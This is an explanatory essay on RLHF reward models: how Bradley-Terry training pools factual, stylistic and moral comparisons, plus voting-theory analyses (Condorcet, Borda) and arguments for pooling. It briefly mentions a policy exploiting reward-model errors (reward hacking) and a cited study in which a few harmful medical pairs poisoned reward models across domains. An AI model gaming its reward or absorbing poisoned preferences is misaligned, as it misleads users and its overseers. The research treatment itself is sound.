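# Pooling factual, stylistic and moral comparisons in a single reward model

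## Preference comparisons and the reward model trained on them

A reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's answer a single score, meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator preferred. They then use the reward model's scores in place of annotators' judgments to train the language model on far more answers than people could read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

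An annotator compares two answers to each of three questions. One user asks for the most paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day, and the annotator picks the answer that gives four grams over the one that gives eight. Another asks why the sky is blue, and the annotator picks two dry sentences over a chatty half-page with a joke in it. A third asks whether assisted dying should be legal, and the annotator picks the answer that argues for legalisation over the one that argues against it.

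Factual, stylistic and moral comparisons look the same in a training file, where each record has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In a factual comparison, an answer that recommends eight grams of paracetamol gives the wrong dose whoever is judging. In a stylistic one, an annotator may reject an answer because of a joke that the next annotator may well enjoy. In a moral one, such as a comparison of answers about assisted dying, annotators would split without any of them having made a mistake. Developers usually fit one formula to all three kinds of comparison, using one network that outputs a single number. This network is called a pooled reward model, and researchers disagree about whether the pooling does harm and what should replace it.

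### Collecting the comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes a three-stage pipeline. Developers first take a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on answers written by people. Good human-written answers are expensive, though, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer. Comparing two finished answers is much easier than writing one, so in the second stage annotators compare answers and developers fit the reward model to the annotators' choices. In the third stage, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

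Lambert's course lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* shows several interfaces for collecting comparisons: a public chatbot leaderboard that lets visitors declare a tie, an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early research that requires annotators to favor one answer, and a ChatGPT screen with two answers side by side. Some comparisons need no annotator. In mathematics, for example, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and record the correct one as preferred.

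Most of this detail is lost before training because, as Lambert notes, almost everyone in practice reduces the judgments to "chosen" and "rejected". These labels record the direction of a preference but not its strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The two choices don't show which preference is stronger. Similarly, a record that an annotator chose four grams over eight carries no more weight than a record that she chose the shorter account of the sky.

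Lambert presents preferences as the tool for tasks with no right answer, and illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. This is a fair account of why the method exists, but it describes the data less well, because annotators also spend much of their time comparing answers that are right or wrong.

### Fitting the reward model

The formula that turns choices into numbers comes from two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Kaufmann and colleagues call it the de facto standard for this job. Write $r(x, A)$ for the reward of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry likelihood sets the chance that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$ at

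$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The difference inside it is the margin between the two answers. If the margin is 0, annotators should pick $A$ half the time. They should pick it about 73 percent of the time at a margin of 1, 88 percent at a margin of 2, and 95 percent at a margin of 3.

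Developers then look for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $n$ comparisons, and with $y^w_i$ and $y^l_i$ for the chosen and the rejected answer in comparison $i$, that amounts to minimising the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y^w_i) - r(x_i, y^l_i)\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the comparison adds about 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the model most strongly on the pairs it gets most wrong. The formula ignores what a pair is about, so a 2-point margin implies an 88 percent probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, whether the answers give a dosage or tell a joke.

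The network that computes $r$ is usually a modified language model. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers replace the model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that has a single output. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, the new layer reduces the network's internal summary of a prompt and answer from a list of 4,096 numbers to a single number.

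The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so adding ten to the reward of every answer to a single prompt would not change the likelihood. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) conclude in *HelpSteer2* that an answer with reward 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer with reward 2 on another.

### Training the policy

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Developers adjust it to produce answers with high reward. Liu and colleagues write the objective as

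$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model from the fine-tuning stage. The constant $\tau$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. A common algorithm for optimizing the policy is Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits the size of each update. Some newer methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best known, train the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

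The reward is the only information about people's preferences that the policy receives at this stage. If a warmer tone and a correct dose each add 0.5 to the reward, they are interchangeable under the objective.

### Factual, stylistic and contested comparisons

In a factual comparison, one answer is more correct by a standard independent of the annotators. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma. The user preferred the other model's answer, which was Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source.

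A stylistic comparison depends on taste in things such as length, format or tone. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one in which a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53.

In a contested comparison, the choice between answers depends on a moral or political question on which reasonable people persistently disagree. Assisted dying is a clear example. A real prompt in Zhang and colleagues' study comes close. A user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer rejected the idea while the other began to list some.

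These definitions classify a comparison by what decided the choice, but often several things decide it at once. For example, the assisted dying prompt might receive two answers. Answer A argues for legalisation in three plain sentences and correctly dates the Dutch law on euthanasia to 2002. Answer B argues against legalisation in a warm tone, with tidy bullet points, and dates the same law to 2012. An annotator picks B, perhaps because she opposes assisted dying, likes bullet points, or is tired and did not notice the date. The training file holds only the prompt and the two answers in order of preference. Training then raises B's reward relative to A's, and tends to raise the reward for whatever sets B apart, including the wrong date. Even the South African pair differs in more than accuracy, since the correct answer was also longer and more careful.

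### Two senses of pooling

Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste as qualities that a reward model has to compress into one number. Each is a dimension, a quality on which any answer can be scored. Pooling across dimensions happens within a single prompt. The annotator who chose B had to weigh its bullet points against its wrong date, and the reward model is trained on her choice without any record of how much weight she gave each.

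Pooling across domains is different because annotators never weigh one domain against another. A domain is a class of prompts, such as mathematics, open conversation or politics, and developers pool domains when they train one network on comparisons from all of them. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so no record compares a dose of paracetamol with an opinion on assisted dying. The domains affect one another only because they share a network, and what the network learns from one class of prompts can improve or worsen how it scores answers in another.

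People who object to "pooling" can mean combining criteria such as accuracy and tone into one score, or training on comparisons from every domain together. A remedy for one does not address the other. A developer who scores accuracy and tone separately may still train both scores on all domains at once. One who uses separate reward models for mathematics and politics still has a single score in each model that combines accuracy and tone.

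### Error and disagreement

Two annotators may choose differently because of an error or a disagreement. An annotator makes an error when her choice is wrong by a standard she was trying to meet, such as when she wants the safe dose but misreads the label. Annotators disagree when neither has made an error and they want or value different things.

The distinction between annotator error and disagreement only loosely matches the distinction between factual comparisons and the rest. An annotator told to prefer short answers can pick the long one by accident, which is an error about style. Two annotators can also notice the same small slip in a calculation and still choose different answers, because one thinks it ruins the answer and the other forgives it for the sake of a clear explanation. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that annotators sometimes missed the errors in their data and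 sometimes weighed them differently.

When several people judge the same pair of responses, the standard practice is to keep the majority's choice and discard the rest. This is sensible if the dissenter in a three-to-one vote misread the label, but much harder to defend if she has a different view of assisted dying. The vote looks the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the splits they examined came from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

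### Three datasets

Much of the evidence on pooling comes from a few public datasets, and their makers asked annotators rather different questions.

HH-RLHF is the oldest of the three datasets covered here. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected it at Anthropic and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, so training treats the other reply as the better one. The helpfulness task produced about 118,000 comparisons and the harmlessness task about 44,000. Bai and colleagues then trained preference models, their name for reward models, on a mixture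 of the two.

The researchers deliberately kept the instructions loose and let workers use their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful". They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. When they later judged a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time. It is impossible to tell from that figure how much of the gap comes from error and how much from differences of opinion. The comparisons also contain no split votes to examine, because the worker in the conversation made each choice alone.

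MultiPref was built to have them. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers, and four people judged each pair: two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. They could declare a tie, and otherwise marked their preference as slight or clear. They also gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so the data show some dimensions apart as well as an overall choice. (Published counts of the annotators differ: Zhang and colleagues give 189, Kaufmann and colleagues 227.)

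About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers in HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used a five-point scale for each, which Wang and colleagues number from 0 to 4 and Zhang and colleagues from 1 to 5. Annotators saw the two answers to a prompt one after the other but were not asked to compare them directly, so researchers get a comparison by subtracting one helpfulness rating from the other. Zhang and colleagues count a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

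Wang and colleagues had three people rate each answer, and added two more if the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. They then kept only the three ratings that agreed best, and removed about a tenth of the samples because those ratings were still too far apart. They acknowledged that such gaps can come from subjectivity as well as misunderstanding, but filtered them out because noisy ratings make a reward model worse. This is reasonable for a team that wants a good reward model from 10,000 prompts, but it removed much of the disagreement from the original public release. To study that disagreement, Zhang and colleagues had to go back to the individual annotations, including those from the discarded samples.

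None of the three datasets labels its pairs as factual, stylistic or contested. Anyone who wants to treat these kinds of pairs differently has to sort the pairs first or find a method that works without sorting.

### Four views

One view is that developers should keep the single pooled reward model, because a capable network trained on enough varied comparisons can learn from the prompt which qualities matter. A second is that the reward model should score each dimension separately, so that developers set the trade-off between accuracy and tone openly. A third, more radical view is that each kind of question should have its own procedure: a check against the right answer for facts, learned preferences for taste, and a legitimate collective process for moral and political disputes. A fourth is that developers should keep one model but have it output a distribution of possible scores, to distinguish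 answers that divide people from answers that everybody finds middling.

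## What one likelihood learns from each kind of comparison

The Bradley-Terry likelihood is simple enough that we can calculate what a reward model would learn from unlimited comparisons, which settles part of the dispute between these four views. Pooling domains gives a sharply different result from pooling judgments about the same prompt.

### Pooling across prompts

Take the loss given earlier and group its terms by prompt. If $n_x$ of the $n$ comparisons concern prompt $x$, then

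$$L(r) = \sum_{x} \frac{n_x}{n}\, L_x(r),$$

where $L_x$ is the average loss on the comparisons for that prompt alone. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, start from the same form, an average over prompts. No record spans two prompts, so $L_x$ contains no reward from any other prompt.

If annotators supply unlimited comparisons for every prompt, and the model can set each answer's reward independently, then minimising the sum means minimising each $L_x$ separately. A million extra comparisons of political essays would shrink the weight $n_x/n$ on the paracetamol prompt, but would not change the rewards that minimise that prompt's term. One model trained on mathematics, jokes and politics together would therefore learn the same margins as three models trained separately.

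Real training is far from meeting these conditions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts it with a public chatbot leaderboard that compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per model. That is enough data to estimate a separate score for each model. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ answers come with $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. An answer's reward therefore has to come from features it shares with other answers, including answers from other domains.

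*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof about reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. The best-fitting model can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every annotator prefers the same one. The loss rewards wide margins as well as correct order, and all the margins depend on the same weights. Weights that misrank the unanimous pair can therefore still give the lowest total loss if they widen the margins on many other pairs. The proof concerns answers to a single prompt, but prompts that share weights are coupled in the same way, so in principle many stylistic comparisons could reverse the ranking of a factual pair on which everyone agrees. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens in a large network, whose features are themselves trained.

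### Pooling within a prompt

Even unlimited data does not resolve conflicting judgments about the same two answers. In the earlier example on assisted dying, answer A dates the Dutch law correctly and answer B is warmer. Suppose 90 percent of annotators who judge by accuracy pick A, as do 30 percent of those who judge by tone. If each group supplies half the comparisons, A wins 60 percent of them and gets the higher reward. If the tone group supplies three quarters, A wins 45 percent and B gets the higher reward. How the reward model weighs accuracy against tone therefore depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer happened to collect, and collecting more in the same proportions only reinforces that weighting.

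*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affected a choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the criterion and the annotator's identity. Sometimes the prompt reveals the context, so it is not really hidden. When the researchers first trained on HH-RLHF, their models could infer from the prompt whether to favour helpfulness or harmlessness, and the researchers had to mix the labels to make the problem appear.

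### Facts, and votes as evidence

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, distinguish two views of voting. In one, voters have idiosyncratic preferences, and the purpose of voting is to find a compromise. In the other, some options really are better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones are. Factual comparisons fit the second view well, and a theorem Condorcet published in 1785 explains why pooling votes works for them.

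The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half (competence), and that one voter's being right tells you nothing about whether another is (independence). The probability that the majority is right then grows with the number of voters and approaches 1. If annotators are right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time. For 25 votes the figure is

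$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{25-k} \approx 0.85,$$

and for 101 votes it is about 98 percent.

A reward model gets some of this benefit. With unlimited votes from such annotators, the correct answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons and ends with the higher reward. But the size of the margin is a poor guide to how sure anyone should be that the answer is correct, because it measures how often people pick that answer. Suppose 25 people vote 15 to 10 for the four-gram dose. If both doses were equally plausible beforehand and each person is right 60 percent of the time, the odds that the majority is right are $1.5^{5}$, or about 7.6 to 1. If 250 people split 150 to 100, the odds are $1.5^{50}$, over 600 million to 1. The Bradley-Terry margin that fits the votes is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41, in both cases.

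Developers who keep only the majority's choice follow the theorem more closely. Every record for the pair then favours the same answer, and the margin grows until regularisation or the end of training stops it. But finding a majority takes several votes on the same pair, and most datasets have only one. The "jury" for a dose of paracetamol is then the people who judged similar pairs, and their errors cancel only if the network represents those pairs as similar.

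Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot does not guarantee it, because voters who never speak to one another still share evidence, concepts and methods. These common causes usually make errors cluster. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and 60 percent of annotators believe it is Sydney. A majority of 25 independent voters from that population is right about 15 percent of the time, falling towards zero as the jury grows. The reward model also converges on the wrong answer, with a margin of $\ln 1.5$ in favour of Sydney.

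A later version of the theorem allows for this. It requires only that circumstances favour the truth more often than they mislead, in a precise sense, and that voters are independent given the circumstances. Larger juries are still better, but as juries grow, the majority's accuracy approaches only the share of cases in which circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side. If annotators are right 60 percent of the time on nine tenths of factual prompts and 40 percent of the time on the rest, a single vote is right 58 percent of the time, a majority of 25 votes is right about 78 percent of the time, and no number of votes can raise this above 90 percent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe a result of this kind by calling large crowds "fallible but better than small groups". For reward models, adding annotators will remove scattered mistakes, but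 correcting a shared misconception, or a shared liking for answers with web links that nobody clicks, requires a check from outside the pool.

### Taste, and what a margin records

In matters of taste, there may be no true value for the votes to estimate. Sun and colleagues list the assumptions about annotators needed to derive the Bradley-Terry formula: each answer has one fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's utility and picks the answer with the higher total, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a person's liking for jokes in an explanation of the sky is a bias around the true value that the reward model is trained to estimate.

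The formula does not depend on that story. Imagine a population in which everyone would prefer the short account of the sky if they read carefully, but all of them are in a hurry and pick the long one 40 percent of the time. Imagine another in which 60 percent always prefer the short account, 40 percent always prefer the long one, and no one ever slips. Comparisons from either population split 60 to 40, and the margin $m$ that fits them solves $\sigma(m) = 0.6$, so

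$$m = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41.$$

Annotator error and disagreement between annotators give exactly the same reward. Showing each annotator the same pair twice could separate them, because hurried annotators would repeat their choice only 52 percent of the time, while opinionated annotators would always repeat it. A dataset with one anonymous choice per person lacks this information.

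For a stylistic comparison, the margin therefore accurately records how the population splits, but it does not measure how much the difference matters. A layout that 95 percent of annotators like gets a margin of 2.94, about seven times the margin for a factual correction that only 60 percent of them notice.

### From margin to policy

What the split does to the language model depends on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Most authors write the weight of that penalty as β (it is the τ of the objective given earlier). Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the policy that maximises the objective:

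$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gives the odds between them, which are the reference odds times $\exp(m/\beta)$. With two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, a margin of $\ln 1.5$ and β = 0.1, the odds are

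$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ln 1.5}{0.1}\right) = 1.5^{10} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1.$$

A 60/40 split among annotators has become a 98/2 split in the model's outputs. The table shows the share of outputs that give the more popular answer, again assuming that the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

| β | Annotators split 55/45 | Annotators split 60/40 | Annotators split 75/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
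| 1 | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the annotators' split. Lower values exaggerate the split, and with no penalty the policy always gives the most popular answer, which Raheja and Pochhi call preference collapse. The odds also depend on the reference model. If it favoured the less popular answer nine to one, the odds in favour of the more popular answer at β = 0.1 would be about 6 to 1 instead of 58 to 1.

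This exaggeration is welcome for facts, provided the majority is right. If two annotators in five misread a label and prefer an answer recommending eight grams of paracetamol, the model should not recommend that dose to two users in five. Even a ratio of 58 to 1 is uncomfortable, because one user in 59 still gets the wrong dose. When the majority is wrong, the model repeats almost every time a misconception that only a modest majority of annotators held.

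On questions of taste, a policy that exaggerates the majority preference can please more users than one that matches the split. For example, say 60 percent of users prefer short explanations and 40 percent prefer long ones. If the model knows nothing about who is asking, always writing short explanations pleases 60 percent of users, while writing them 60 percent of the time pleases a user with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52 percent. But the minority then almost never gets what it likes, and a model that could learn from the prompt or an earlier conversation which length a reader prefers could please nearly everyone.

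On a contested question, satisfying the most users is a doubtful aim. If 60 percent of annotators favour the essay for legalising assisted dying, the policy with β = 0.1 gives 58 out of 59 users the case for legalisation. Setting β to 1 would give 40 percent of users, chosen at random, the opposite case, and that percentage would depend on whom the company hired to annotate. I don't expect many people on either side of the debate to endorse either arrangement.

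The standard objective applies a single β to all domains, even though they separate in the reward loss. A developer who lowers β to get doses right therefore also makes the model favor the majority's choice more strongly on every question of taste or politics where annotators lean one way.

### Contested questions and the Borda count

Someone who believes that moral questions have right answers might want to treat contested comparisons as votes on the truth. The jury theorems do not rule this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require a fact that makes one option correct independently of the vote, but a standard that a society had already constructed would suffice. One would still have to show that annotators are right more often than wrong about assisted dying, and that their errors do not come from a shared upbringing or culture. The question must also be unambiguous,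 and "which answer is better?" could mean the better-argued essay or the better policy. Unless all these conditions are met, training a reward model on contested comparisons fits Conitzer and Sandholm's other view, in which votes are combined into a compromise, and one can ask which rule is used to combine them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rule is the Borda count, which scores each answer by the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. They assume a finite set of answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, unlimited comparisons, and a reward that can take any value for each answer. Under these assumptions, the learned reward ranks the answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores, however hidden context influences the annotators' choices.

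The proof is short. Write $p(a,c)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $c$. At the minimum of the loss its slope in each reward is zero, which gives, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side is the total win rate the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the one annotators produced. Adding ½ to both sides, for a comparison of $a$ with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer, so a higher reward goes with a higher total win rate. Only the sums have to match, so the individual predicted win rates may all be wrong. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry, though the early authors assumed that choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

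In a simple example of the rule, answer A argues for legalising assisted dying, B sets out both sides, and C argues against it. Sixty percent of annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of annotators prefer A to both B and C. Solving the equations gives rewards of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, but only 40 percent do. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy gives B about 21 times as often as A. If C is removed, only the comparison between A and B remains, so A has the higher reward and the policy gives A 58 times as often as B.

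*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure, in which five people rank colours. Red beats blue by 7 points to 6, though three of the five put blue first. The paper calls this outcome counterintuitive, but I am not sure it is, at least for the essays. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broad acceptability over a narrower majority. An even-handed account of assisted dying that nobody ranks last is a respectable answer for a public chatbot to give. The classic complaint about Borda is that it favours the bland over the distinctive, but some people will count that as a merit on a contested question.

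C's role is harder to defend. Nobody ranks C first, and everyone prefers B to it, yet it determines which of the other two scores higher. In Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, developers may draw some answers more often than others, and the score is an average over the answers drawn. In this example, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of those answers. C's share depends on what the language model happened to generate when the developers collected their pairs, including how many near-copies of the same essay it produced. Halpern and colleagues report a repair that gives less weight to answers that are similar to each other, but someone must then decide when two essays count as similar.

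Annotators can exploit the rule too. If the 60 percent who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, the scores would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counts are known to create an incentive to misreport.

The same rule is easier to justify when there is a correct answer to find. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) describes Peyton Young's result that, if votes are noisy enough, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be the best. Conitzer and Sandholm show that Borda is a maximum likelihood estimator under at least one simple model of independent errors. When careless annotators compare several candidate doses, evidence is scarce, so it makes sense to consider each answer's record against all the others. When the options are three essays on assisted dying, there is no error to average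 out, and the other two essays' records against essay C only give information about C.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes an ideal case, and ordinary data handling changes the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers who reduce each pair to its majority verdict before training switch to a different voting rule. That rule, Copeland's, ranks options by how many pairwise majorities they win. In the example, A comes first because it beats both rivals. This preprocessing step looks like routine noise removal, but it determines whether the model favors one side on assisted dying.

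Most pairs have a single label, so a majority verdict is impossible. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) proves that in this situation the reward model gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other, whenever the labels contain one. The paper offers this as an explanation of why the method works well in practice. The result is less reassuring when annotators are divided, because the winner in the recorded labels then depends on who happened to judge each pair. Suppose a different random annotator judges each of the three pairs in the example. A beats both rivals in 36 percent of such datasets, and B does in 40 percent. In the other 24 percent, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no winner.

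Cycles like this can persist even with unlimited data, and no single score can represent them. Dong and colleagues consider a cycle of three answers in which two thirds of annotators prefer each answer to the next. The log-odds of these preferences sum to $3 \ln 2$ around the cycle, but the reward differences must sum to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. The conflict would not arise in a network that could not tell the answers apart. More generally, the paper shows that a richer representation loses less information about the answers but can expose more conflicts that a single number cannot fit.

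*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that the Borda result holds only when rewards are unrestricted, and that a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features cannot implement the Borda count. Large neural networks lie between these extremes. I would treat the Borda count as a good description of the direction in which the likelihood pushes rewards, not as a prediction of how a particular reward model will rank three particular essays.

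Policy training then hides the remaining disagreement. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) observes that, without the penalty, the policy always gives the answer with the highest Borda score, so its output does not show the lack of consensus.

### What comparisons leave out

A compromise can also be judged by expected utility, which is how much good an answer does on average, counting how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues split each person's utility for an answer into the population average and a personal deviation. They show that the learned order matches the order by expected utility if the deviations are independent from answer to answer and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution is not too unusual.

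Random misreading fits this condition fairly well, which is a further reason to trust the likelihood on facts. Contested answers violate it, because some essays divide people far more than others. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose answer could include a paragraph about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 percent of users are well off and lose 1 unit each because the paragraph wastes their time, while the remaining 20 percent gain 20 units each. The paragraph is worth 3.2 units on average, but it loses 80 percent of its comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor answers without it.

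Majority rule is only part of the explanation. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct three options with average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2. The majority agrees with expected utility on every pair, but Borda still puts the second option first. This happens because a Borda score replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking of all the answers, so strong feelings count only through their effect on the ranking. The researchers consider this an advantage because it protects the policy from a small group with extreme demands, but it also fails the students who need the grant.

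No algorithm can recover how strongly people prefer an answer from comparisons alone. An example with two answers, A and B, is enough to prove this. Suppose everyone assigns A a utility of 0. In one population, half the people assign B a utility of 3 and half assign it −1, so B is better on average by 1. In another, half assign B a utility of 1 and half assign it −3, so B is worse on average by 1. Exactly half of each population prefers B, so even unlimited comparisons could not distinguish the two populations. Any method that picks the better answer for one must therefore pick the worse answer for the other. Halpern and colleagues extend this result to annotators who choose noisily. They also note that a population of indifferent people produces the same even split as one divided into two camps with strong opposing preferences.

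Asking annotators for slightly more would help. According to work surveyed by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator are enough, under some structural assumptions, to identify the types of people in the population, and the time an annotator takes to choose also carries information about how strongly she feels. Raheja and Pochhi report that separating annotators into types requires rankings of at least three answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead leave the comparisons as they are and train a model to output a range of scores, which can show that people or criteria conflict but not who is right.

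## The case for a single pooled reward model

A language model asked about assisted dying has to give one answer, even if its developers have scored accuracy, warmth and balance separately. To train it, they must decide which candidate answers to make more likely, which can mean weighing a wrong date against a pleasant tone. Separate scores only postpone this trade-off. A pooled reward model learns it from annotators who compared whole answers in context. A wrong year spoils a summary of the Dutch euthanasia law but hardly matters in a limerick, and annotators can account for that difference without anyone specifying how much accuracy matters relative to charm. The resulting trade-off depends on whose comparisons the developer collected, but a developer who sets the weights by hand also imposes a choice on everyone, often with less evidence about what people want.

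### Different standards in one network

A single score doesn't imply a single standard, because the reward model's input includes the prompt. Suppose $q_k(x,A)$ measures how well answer $A$ does on quality $k$, such as accuracy or humour. A pooled model can represent a reward of the form

$$r(x,A) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, q_k(x,A),$$

where the weight $w_k(x)$ changes with the prompt. Accuracy can count for nearly everything on the paracetamol question and for almost nothing in a poem about a goldfish. The network has no explicit weights of this kind, but because the Bradley-Terry loss is a sum over prompts, it can learn the same function.

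*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) provides some evidence that real reward models can switch standards. One of its tests pairs a morally acceptable action with an unacceptable one. When every pair came with the same generic question, a 70-billion-parameter reward model called INF-ORM scored the acceptable action higher only 39 percent of the time. When the prompt included an instruction suited to the task, it did so 99.6 percent of the time. Only the prompt differed between the two conditions. This result supports pooling when the prompt makes the standard clear, but it also suggests that a pooled model may apply the wrong standard when the prompt leaves it open.

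*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) objects that if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley-Terry fit may raise the weight of detail and politeness everywhere, including on prompts where neither matters. In the formula, $w_k(x)$ would then be nearly constant. The likelihood doesn't determine whether this happens, because that depends on the network and the data.

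### Transfer and cost

Pooling also lets comparisons from one domain improve judgment in another. An annotator might reject a proof because it skips a step, or a visa guide because it leaves out a form. The fault is similar in both cases, so a network that learns to detect omissions in proofs may need fewer examples of them in visa guides. Breadth matters for the policy too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that policy performance drops significantly when the reward model's training prompts come from a different mix than the policy's.

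Bad data in one part of a pooled dataset can also damage a reward model's judgments in other areas. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models that learned to prefer harmful answers from just 1,000 medical or financial pairs. The model trained on medical pairs preferred the harmful answer in 97 percent of legal pairs and 83 percent of financial pairs, but in only 55 percent of pairs about relationships.

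The practical argument for pooling is that it saves compute and labelling work. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, a reward model scores an answer in a single pass through the network. A reasoning model that acts as a judge may write thousands of words first, which takes a lot of compute when policy training produces millions of answers. Pooling also needs no labels for the kind of comparison, so developers can use existing datasets as they are. They don't have to decide, for example, whether two essays that differ in their politics, their tone and one date form a factual pair or a contested one.

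### A benchmark with two halves

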